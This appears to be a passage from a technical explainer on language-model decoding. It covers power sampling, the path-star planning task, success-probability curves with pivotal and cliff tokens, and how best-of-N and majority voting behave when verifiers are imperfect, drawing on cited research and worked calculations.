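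Power sampling came close to GRPO training on mathematics for the Qwen model and beat it on programming for both models. But the lower temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen on MATH500. The comparison with GRPO is also weak for Phi, because GRPO training barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

Karan and Du estimate that their method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ from rollouts instead, and report latency over 10 times lower than the original method's. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by concentrating the rewriting on the few places where the model is uncertain about the next token, since the power distribution differs from the base model mainly there.

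It is unclear whether the power distribution itself explains the improvement. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that existing samplers don't get close to it with a realistic amount of computation and behave more like a search that keeps whichever text is most probable. For comparison, they had the model generate 16 responses in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most probable. This simple method solved 70.0% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the sampler from *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

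Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning raised the MATH500 score from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 35.1% to 41.0%. For Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuning did worse on MATH500 than the *Power-SMC* sampler. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the answers became very short, much like the empty translations of 2019. The cruder samplers had avoided this problem because they never matched the power distribution.

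In our worked tree, ordinary sampling succeeds 25% of the time, but the power distribution succeeds 8% of the time with α = 2 and 0.7% with α = 4, because the most probable response is wrong. Power sampling does look ahead, but it favors probable text whether or not it is correct, so it improves reasoning only where the model's more probable responses also tend to be correct.

### The path-star task

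If the model's probabilities already took account of what comes later, the decoder would have less work to do. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task to test whether training produces such probabilities. In a path-star graph, d separate paths of equal length lead out from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write the path between them. Here is a tiny case with two paths:

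- Connections: 7→4, 5→2, 2→9, 5→7
- Start: 5
- Goal: 4
- Answer: 5, 7, 4

The only hard choice comes right after the start, where both 2 and 7 are possible. The simplest way to decide is to work backward from the goal, noting that 4 comes after 7 and 7 comes after 5. Once the model has written 7, it only needs to look up the connection that starts there.

In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it learns to predict 4, the 7 is already in its input, so it can look up 7→4 without any planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start. The model therefore has only one token per example from which to learn the whole backward search, and a partly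 correct search predicts that token no better than guessing. Under some assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from this token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps.

The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba models, which have a different architecture. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing among the d paths. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first node. The models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

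Two changes to the training helped. Models trained to write the path backward, from goal to start, learned the task easily because each step is then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct earlier tokens also worked on some of the easier graphs. Without those tokens, the model had to predict the whole path from the graph, and it learned the nodes near the goal first.

This failure is different from the accumulation of small errors, which is a common objection to next-token prediction. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens, but a decoder that detects errors and backtracks could still recover. On the path-star task, the model hasn't learned which first node is right, so its probabilities don't help a decoder choose one. A verifier would still help, since a model that guesses among d paths needs d samples on average to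 find the right one.

### How much planning models can learn

Later work shows that the failure depends heavily on the details of training. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers could not learn the task even on nine-node graphs in the standard setup. But they could learn it, still with teacher forcing, after modest changes such as hiding or replacing some earlier tokens during training. Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they give the model easier pieces of the backward search to learn first. For example, if the first node is hidden, predicting the second requires the same search with one less step. None of the methods kept working as the graphs grew.

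Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the cheat by asking only for the first node. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, so it couldn't learn from easier ones first. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan up to three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. These figures are generous, because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one of the numbers of paths tested.

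Learning still broke down without the cheat, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. The models' capacity doesn't explain it either. Models that had learned five steps could handle up to eight on new graphs, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps taught them nothing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. They then trained models to write out the backward search before answering, which turns one hard prediction into many easy ones. These models solved graphs that required 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

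A model can also plan much further if it has memorized the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one very large path-star graph for all their examples. The model learned every connection separately, in both directions, but was trained on complete paths to only some of the goals. It then found the paths to the remaining goals, including the hard first node. Its internal representations of the nodes were arranged by distance in the graph, so finding the right direction took roughly one step instead of a long chain of lookups. The researchers could not fully explain why training produces this arrangement when a plain list of connections would fit the data equally well.

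### Does the training objective reward planning?

Blondel and colleagues disagree that the training objective is short-sighted. They prove that the best possible next-token predictor under teacher forcing reproduces the exact distribution over complete responses, so its probabilities take the future into account. On the path-star task, a model that relies on the cheat and guesses the first node has an average loss of log d at that node, while a model that plans has a loss of 0. The objective therefore favors planning, even though it gives the model many easier tokens to learn from.

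Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution, but they claim that training may not find the right one. The theorem doesn't address this claim. It treats the model as a table that can hold any value for any prefix, and Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out optimization and approximation errors. It also concerns the average loss over all possible prompts, whereas the path-star models fit their training examples almost perfectly and failed on new ones.

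Even an ideal predictor looks ahead only to the text that is likely to follow. If the people who wrote the training text often started with a bad approach, the ideal predictor will often do so too. The base model in our worked tree could match its training data perfectly and still write A 70% of the time.

### Evidence of planning inside models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports direct evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they activated features for a different word, in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line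 with that word about 70% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and saw the line change. But the plan was only a line long, and we can't tell which stage of training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan, since it had further training after learning to predict text.

Xu and colleagues' small transformer shows signs of searching backward. On graphs with three or more paths, its attention (the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens) concentrated on the connections between the goal and the start when it succeeded, but spread almost evenly over all the paths when it failed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar backward mechanism in transformers trained to predict two tokens at once.

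### Training models to look further ahead

Several methods change the training so that the model has to account for more than the next token. The simplest adds information about what comes later to the training text. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), models learned to write an intermediate goal before the path, which let them solve longer path-star problems. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, can start from the goal and work backward. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), these models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths, although some training runs got stuck.

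Latent look-ahead leaves the text unchanged. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, ICLR 2026), the model pauses at selected positions and feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps. Training compares the result of each step with the actual token that many places ahead, so the model has to form a rough prediction of the next few tokens before it commits to one. The model substantially outperformed ordinary next-token models on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, a logical reasoning task.

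All of these methods learn from example solutions, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try its own paths and rewards those that reach the goal. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two kinds of reinforcement learning on path-finding in graphs. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of tokens in responses that earn a high reward, while Q-learning trains the model's scores to satisfy a Bellman equation. The analysis finds that learning from examples can teach a model which nodes tend to appear together instead of which ones are connected, and that exploration is the main reason reinforcement learning does better. Policy gradient training gradually reduced the variety of valid paths the model produced, even after the model had reached perfect accuracy. Q-learning could preserve that variety and learn from paths generated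 by another policy, but it needed a carefully designed reward to learn the right values.

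## How the chance of success changes token by token

Every prefix a model writes has a value V^π(s), the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly, whether or not it plans ahead. Anyone who can run the model can estimate this value. The estimates along a response form a curve that starts at the model's success rate on the prompt, ends at 1 or 0, and shows where the chance of a correct answer rose or fell.

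### Estimating a value from rollouts

The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by random sampling. We cut a response after some token, let the model finish it N times, and take the share of correct answers. If the true value is p, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With N = 64 and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06. To measure the effect of one token, we need two estimates, one before it and one after, and their difference has a standard error of about 0.09. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

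The number of tokens needed to run rollouts from every position grows with the square of the response length. In a response of T tokens, a rollout from position t generates about T − t tokens, so N rollouts from every position generate roughly NT²/2 tokens. With 64 rollouts per position, that is 32 million tokens for a response of 1,000 tokens and 12.8 billion for one of 20,000.

With few rollouts, the curve looks jagged everywhere. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whether the jaggedness is real by sampling up to 1,000 rollouts at every token while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions. Differences between independent batches of N rollouts shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N, as pure sampling noise would. With that noise reduced, the curve had long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sudden changes. To save computation,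 the researchers used a program that locates the sudden changes and averages the estimates between them. With 5 to 30 rollouts at every fourth token, averaging was about as accurate as using three to five times as many rollouts without it, although it didn't help near the largest changes.

### How much a token can matter

The Bellman recursion limits what such a curve can look like. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so if V_other is the average value after every token except a, then

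V^π(s) = π(a | s) V^π(sa) + (1 − π(a | s)) V_other

Subtracting this from V^π(sa) gives

V^π(sa) − V^π(s) = (1 − π(a | s)) (V^π(sa) − V_other)

With a 0/1 reward, the last bracket is between −1 and 1, so a token can change the value by at most 1 minus its own probability. In our worked tree, C has probability 0.1 after A and raises the value by 0.9, the most it could. A token with probability 0.99 can change the value by at most 0.01.

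There is also a limit on the whole response. The change at each token (its advantage) averages zero whatever came before, so the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the final reward:

Σ_t E[(V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t))²] = V^π(x) (1 − V^π(x))

In the tree, both sides equal 0.1875. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average. A change of 0.2 contributes 0.04 to that total, so a response can contain at most 6.25 changes of that size on average, however long it is. If the total were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, each change would be only about 0.016. So even without measurements, we know that few tokens in a long response can change the chance of success much. The measurements also show that the changes are uneven, with most tokens barely affecting the chance of success.

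### Pivotal tokens

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search for these few tokens to help train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. In one example, GPT-4o solved a mathematics problem 31% of the time, and the chance of success after each token of one correct solution was estimated from 529 completions. The token "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, turned a likely failure into a likely success. A later token with a probability of 0.12 put the solution at risk again. If DPO used this whole solution as a preferred response, it would strongly encourage the risky token, because its updates are large for improbable tokens in preferred responses.

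Pivotal token search finds the large changes without measuring every position:

1. Estimate the value at both ends of a segment, starting with the whole response.
2. Stop if the two values differ by less than a threshold or the segment is a single token.
3. Otherwise, split the segment and repeat the procedure on each part.

A single token that changes the chance of success by a large amount is called pivotal. If the chance of success changes sharply once in a 1,024-token response and is otherwise flat, finding that token by repeatedly halving the segment requires estimates at about 12 positions. The search can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within a segment. Abdin and colleagues skipped questions with a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8, where pivotal tokens are rare.

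Each training pair consists of a prefix, a next token that raises the chance of success and another that lowers it. DPO compares just those two tokens. Without this stage of training, Phi-4's final score fell from 56.1 to 52.4 on GPQA and from 80.4 to 77.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, Phi-4 could either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

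### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, estimated the chance of success at every token instead of searching. They took one response from each of seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (grade-school mathematics), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. They ran 64 rollouts at each position of these 1,610 responses, stopping early if the estimated chance of success stayed at 0 for 20 tokens in a row. This took 4,047 hours of computation on A100 GPUs.

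A cliff token is one at which the estimated value drops by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference and 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 95% level. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 doesn't qualify, because the threshold there is 0.24. A drop from 0.2 to 0 does, because estimates near 0 are less noisy and the threshold is 0.18. The researchers found 709 cliff tokens, in 358 of the responses. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most continuations from there were wrong.

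To check that cliff tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the incorrect responses that contained one and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. These are some of the success rates:

| Model and problems | Responses | Before the token | After the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
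| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM1K | 20 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH500 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM1K | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect is large and clear. The last three rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Every cliff was a drop of at least 0.18 when the researchers detected it, so an average drop of 0.09 or 0.11 in fresh samples suggests that some of the cliffs were partly or wholly noise. Even if the true value stayed at exactly 0.5, noise alone would make the test report about three cliffs in every 1,000 tokens.

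The types of cliff token point the same way. Ko and colleagues found that between 38% and 82% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, were the greedy choice, and divided them into three types:

- A deterministic cliff is a greedy token that the model was at least 99% certain to write.
- An uncertain cliff is a greedy token about which the model was less sure.
- A sampled-off cliff is a token other than the most probable one.

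| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Near-certain greedy tokens among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% |

The deterministic cliffs, which are large drops at tokens the model was almost certain to produce, must be sampling noise or some other artifact of the measurement. A token with a probability of 99% can't lower the chance of success by more than 0.01, so a true drop of 0.18 is impossible at such a token. The rollouts also used the same sampling settings as the original responses, and those settings discard improbable tokens, so a rollout from just before a deterministic cliff would always produce the same token. These cliffs therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that larger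 models fail less through unlucky sampling and more through high-probability choices.

We can use the cliffs at near-certain tokens to estimate how many cliffs are false. Qwen3-8B had 96 cliffs, and 46 of them were at near-certain tokens, which made up 69.1% of all tokens. If noise affects all kinds of token equally, these 46 false cliffs imply about 67 false cliffs overall. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 42 out of 127. These estimates are rough, but they fit the resampling results, in which a much larger share of the Llama cliffs remained. Larger Qwen models probably have fewer real cliffs.

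Noise may also explain why coarser measurements missed most cliffs. When Ko and colleagues compared values only at every fourth token, they detected 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to drops followed by quick recoveries, but one bad estimate would produce the same pattern.

### Losing and regaining the chance of success

Of the 358 responses with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended with the correct answer. False cliffs inflate this figure, because those responses never lost their chance of success. But the resampling test shows real recoveries too. For 86% of Llama-3.1-8B's failed GSM1K responses, at least one of 64 new continuations after the first cliff was correct. On an AIME problem, Qwen3-4B's estimated value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither drop occurred at the arithmetic error. The value then rose to 0.80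 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

Zicheng Lin and colleagues earlier studied critical tokens, where the estimated value reaches 0 and then stays below 0.05. By that point, much of the drop in value has often already happened. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, Ko and colleagues found that continuing from just before the critical token succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% from just before the first cliff (counting responses without such a token as failures). To undo a mistake, a decoder should therefore usually go back further than the point where all its rollouts fail.

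### Curves for long reasoning

Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode turned off, so their results don't cover the long explorations that reasoning models write before answering. Estimating the chance of success at every token of those explorations would take a great deal of compute, and the available studies measure it at wider intervals.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided each response into 20 chunks and ran 128 rollouts at each boundary, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. The table covers correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes failed. Of the four models, only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

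| Model | Gain of 40 points or more in one chunk | No drop over 10 points between chunks | Drop of 30 points or more | Value below 5% until the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

The second column of figures is the least reliable, because noise alone can produce a 10-point drop even with 128 rollouts. Llama-3.1-70B is about as erratic as Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-32B is steadier than both, although Bachmann and colleagues describe the reasoning models as more erratic. The last column mostly reflects lucky guesses, in which the final answer doesn't follow from the working.

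Large drops in correct responses are notable because the value must rise on average along them. Conditioning on success multiplies each next token's probability by V^π(sa) / V^π(s), as in the limit of a weak KL penalty. The expected next value is then Σ_a π(a | s) V^π(sa)² / V^π(s). This is at least V^π(s) because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. In our tree, the average value along correct responses goes from 0.25 to 0.46 to 1. For the same reason, we should expect more cliffs in wrong responses than in correct ones, even if every token were a matter of luck.

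Researchers have also taken measurements sentence by sentence. Bigelow and colleagues found the same scaling of noise when they resampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, after each sentence, though they limited its continuations to 1,536 tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares the answers a model reaches after writing a given sentence with those it reaches after writing one with a different meaning. Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, such as when it began to backtrack, affected the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or calculated.

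An idea can be important even if the value barely changes where it first appears. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often reintroduce an idea after a researcher removes it. The first appearance then has little effect on the value because the model would probably have had the idea later anyway.

### The same text with another model continuing

How much a step raises the chance of success depends on the model. Bachmann and colleagues give an example in which a Qwen2.5 model solves a word problem about a walk to a coffee shop. Setting up two equations and finding the walking speed barely raised its chance of success. The chance rose much more when it then substituted the speed into an equation to find the time spent in the shop. Most people would find the first part harder, but this model could do it reliably and often failed at the second.

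The researchers also had Qwen3-0.6B continue from the first 20% of a response by Qwen3-32B, which greatly improved its results on AIME 2025. Partial reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer, helped too, but less. A good prefix can thus help several models, but its exact value must be measured separately for each one, and again after training, because training changes the policy.

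### Is an uncertain token an important one?

Running rollouts at every token of every answer takes too much computation, so developers look for a less demanding way to decide where to branch. The obvious candidate is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which the model computes anyway. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that even punctuation marks can be turning points, so a token's appearance is a poor guide to where to branch.

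*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) argues that entropy is also a poor guide to where to branch, because it mostly measures how much the wording can vary. Entropy is high when "so" and "thus" are equally likely, for example, even if both lead to the same answers. The paper instead proposes interrupting the model at line breaks with a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reading its probabilities for the first token of the answer. A line that changes these probabilities a lot is a good place to branch.

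In one case, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think solved an AIME geometry problem in about 67,000 characters. Of ten branching points chosen by entropy, six fell in the last quarter of the solution, where all 16 rollouts at each boundary were already correct. All ten points chosen by the answer probe fell in the first 26%, where the estimated value was still changing. But many of those changes were between 0.06 and 0.19, which sampling noise could explain with 16 rollouts.

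In the systematic comparison, the researchers used each method to choose ten points on a measured value curve, joined them with straight lines and added up the errors. On AIME problems, averaged over four models, the error was 4.17 for random points, 4.10 for entropy, 4.07 for the answer probe and 4.00 for the best method, which uses the model's internal activations. The best possible ten points gave 2.87, although some of that advantage came from fitting noise. Entropy was barely better than chance, and none of the other methods came close to finding the real turning points.

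When branches were placed during reinforcement learning, using the probe led to a higher average mathematics score than using entropy for OLMo-3-7B (23.3% versus 20.7%). For Qwen3-4B, both methods led to an average of 28.7%.

Entropy's poor record comes partly from how developers use it. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* that the highest-entropy tokens tend to sit close together, so a search that branches at them keeps branching in the same few places. With a fixed budget, the chance of finding at least one correct answer was 10.0% with random branching points, 12.0% with the highest-entropy tokens and 13.3% with evenly spaced points. Branching at the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy raised it to 17.3%.

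*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from using uncertainty to choose where to branch. The method generates up to 2,048 tokens greedily, returns to the least confident token and samples 32 continuations from there. On three reasoning models, a majority vote over these continuations was usually about as accurate as a vote over 32 complete responses, and used 3 to 30% fewer tokens. This is weaker evidence that uncertainty is a good guide, because branching at any point would save tokens by sharing the text before it.

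The limit on how much a token can change the value reconciles most of these findings. A token that changes the value by 0.2 must have had a probability of at most 0.8, so a decoder can safely ignore tokens the model was nearly certain to write. In Ko and colleagues' data, 64 to 78% of all tokens had a probability of at least 99%. Among the rest, entropy doesn't show whether the model is choosing between methods or between synonyms. The limit for a whole line depends on the line's probability. A line of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.37 and could change the value by up to 0.63, even though the model was nearly certain of each token.

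## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

A decoder that cannot tell which tokens matter can leave the writing to the model and choose among finished answers. Best-of-N works like this:

1. Sample N complete responses from the base model, independently of each other.
2. Compute the outcome reward of each response.
3. Return the response with the highest reward, choosing at random if several tie.

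Wang and colleagues count best-of-N sampling among the ways of tackling their Bellman equation. It takes future outcomes into account by scoring each response on its final result, but it doesn't use those scores to guide the choice of individual tokens. If a derivation goes wrong on its third line, the model still writes the rest, and the next sample starts again from the prompt.

If the base model has probability p of success on a prompt, best-of-N with a perfect verifier succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula applies to the provers that keep the best of K endings. In our worked tree p is 0.25, so best-of-N succeeds 44% of the time with two samples, 68% with four and 90% with eight. If p were 0.001, it would need 2,302 samples to reach 90%.

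### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Best-of-N changes how likely each token is to appear in the output, even though it only chooses among complete responses. With N = 8 and the original 0/1 rewards, the returned response starts with B about 66% of the time, compared with 30% for the base model.

With a 0/1 reward, best-of-N is one of the KL-penalized policies π_β. Like the others, it raises the total probability of correct answers but keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. In the tree, best-of-8 is the optimal policy for β ≈ 0.30, but the matching β depends on the prompt. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-8 corresponds to β ≈ 0.48, a stronger penalty.

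For graded rewards without ties, we can compute the KL divergence from the base model exactly. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For one random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

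The last step uses E[log u] = −1/N. Ties can only make the divergence smaller. For N = 8, the formula gives 1.20, and the true value in our tree is 0.95. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3, so even N = 10,000 gives 8.2. By this measure, best-of-N stays close to the base model. It also can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, because a response has to be among the N samples to be chosen.

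*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-N and the best policy under a KL limit become nearly identical, per token, as responses get longer. The result requires N to grow exponentially with length and the reward to be a sum of terms that each depend on neighboring pieces of text. A correct-or-incorrect score for a finished proof isn't such a sum, so the exact match between the two policies under 0/1 rewards is more relevant for reasoning tasks.

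### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the base model gives to good responses. For a right-or-wrong task this is simply p. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a more general measure, which compares the base model with any better policy π* that we would like to match:

C = E_{y∼π*}[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

A large C means poor coverage. If π* is the base model conditioned on success, every ratio in the average is 1/p, so C is also 1/p, which is 4 in our tree.

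Researchers often report the share of problems that at least one of N samples solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this share with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. But eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of these problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

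No selection rule could have helped the Pythia models, because a rule can only return a response that the model has written. Even a good verifier doesn't help if none of the responses is correct. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Given one valid and one invalid route on a new graph, the model scored the valid one higher 99.3% of the time, but it never wrote a correct cycle itself.

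Low coverage also makes selection less reliable when the reward is imperfect. Suppose p is 0.01 and a reward model scores every response 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, but its scores don't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward model's mean squared error is ε², then in the worst case every selection method falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √(Cε²).

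### Majority voting

Majority voting samples N responses and returns the most common final answer. It needs no reward, only a way to tell when two final answers are the same. Responses that word the same answer differently count toward the same total, so a correct answer does not lose votes because it can be worded in many ways.

As N grows, majority voting settles on the model's most probable final answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the two wrong responses in our tree give the same final answer. Majority voting then succeeds 25% of the time with one sample, 16% with three and 5% with nine. If the wrong responses were instead spread over 75 different answers, each with a probability of 1%, the correct answer would almost always win a vote over many samples.

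*Weighted* majority voting adds up the rewards of the responses that give each answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of both plain and weighted voting converges to a limit, and that the limit is higher for weighted voting if the reward model is better than random. In the tree, if correct responses scored 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, the correct answer's total would grow by an average of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 per sample and the wrong answer's by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the correct answer would win.

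Majority voting and reward models can miss many of the correct answers among the samples. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% at least once in 100 samples and 98.44% in 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved the most raised its success rate only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap somewhat overstates what a better selector could gain, because any sample with the right final answer counts as a solution, and some of the right answers in 10,000 attempts may be lucky guesses.

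### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Unit tests and language-model judges accept some wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success on one prompt when the decoder returns a random accepted response and counts as failing if there is none:

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, and a is the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted. The ratio a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but doesn't change its precision. If the verifier in our tree accepts all correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, best-of-8 succeeds 74% of the time instead of 90%, and drawing more samples can't raise the success rate above 77%.

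So on a single prompt, success levels off. Across many prompts, false positives (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) can still come to dominate the newly accepted answers. Take 100 problems, half with p = 0.5 and half with p = 0.001, and a verifier that accepts all correct answers and 2% of wrong ones:

| Samples per problem | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
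| 1 | 25.1 | 1.5 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 10.1 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 0.0 |

Going from 10 to 100 samples per problem adds fewer than 2 right answers and about 33 wrong ones. After 10 samples the easy problems already have answers, so nearly all the new answers come from the hard problems, where an accepted answer is 20 times as likely to be wrong as right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, five samples per problem is best.

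Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in simple programming tasks. They used a short set of tests as the verifier and a much longer set to judge whether programs were actually correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even with no penalty for computation. False positives rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain this difference.

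Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier had accepted some answers and rejected others. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. They judged 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models doing the same check flagged only 24% and 13% in the last group, so an automatic audit would have missed at least half of the errors the experts found there.

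A stronger model can have a higher rate of false positives, meaning that more of its wrong programs pass the tests, even though fewer of its accepted programs are wrong. Iyengar finds that the tests for the HumanEval programming tasks accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues find that accepted programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Both can be true because the first result is a share of wrong programs and the second is a share of accepted programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is only about 3%, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

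Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes are sufficiently independent. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate was almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

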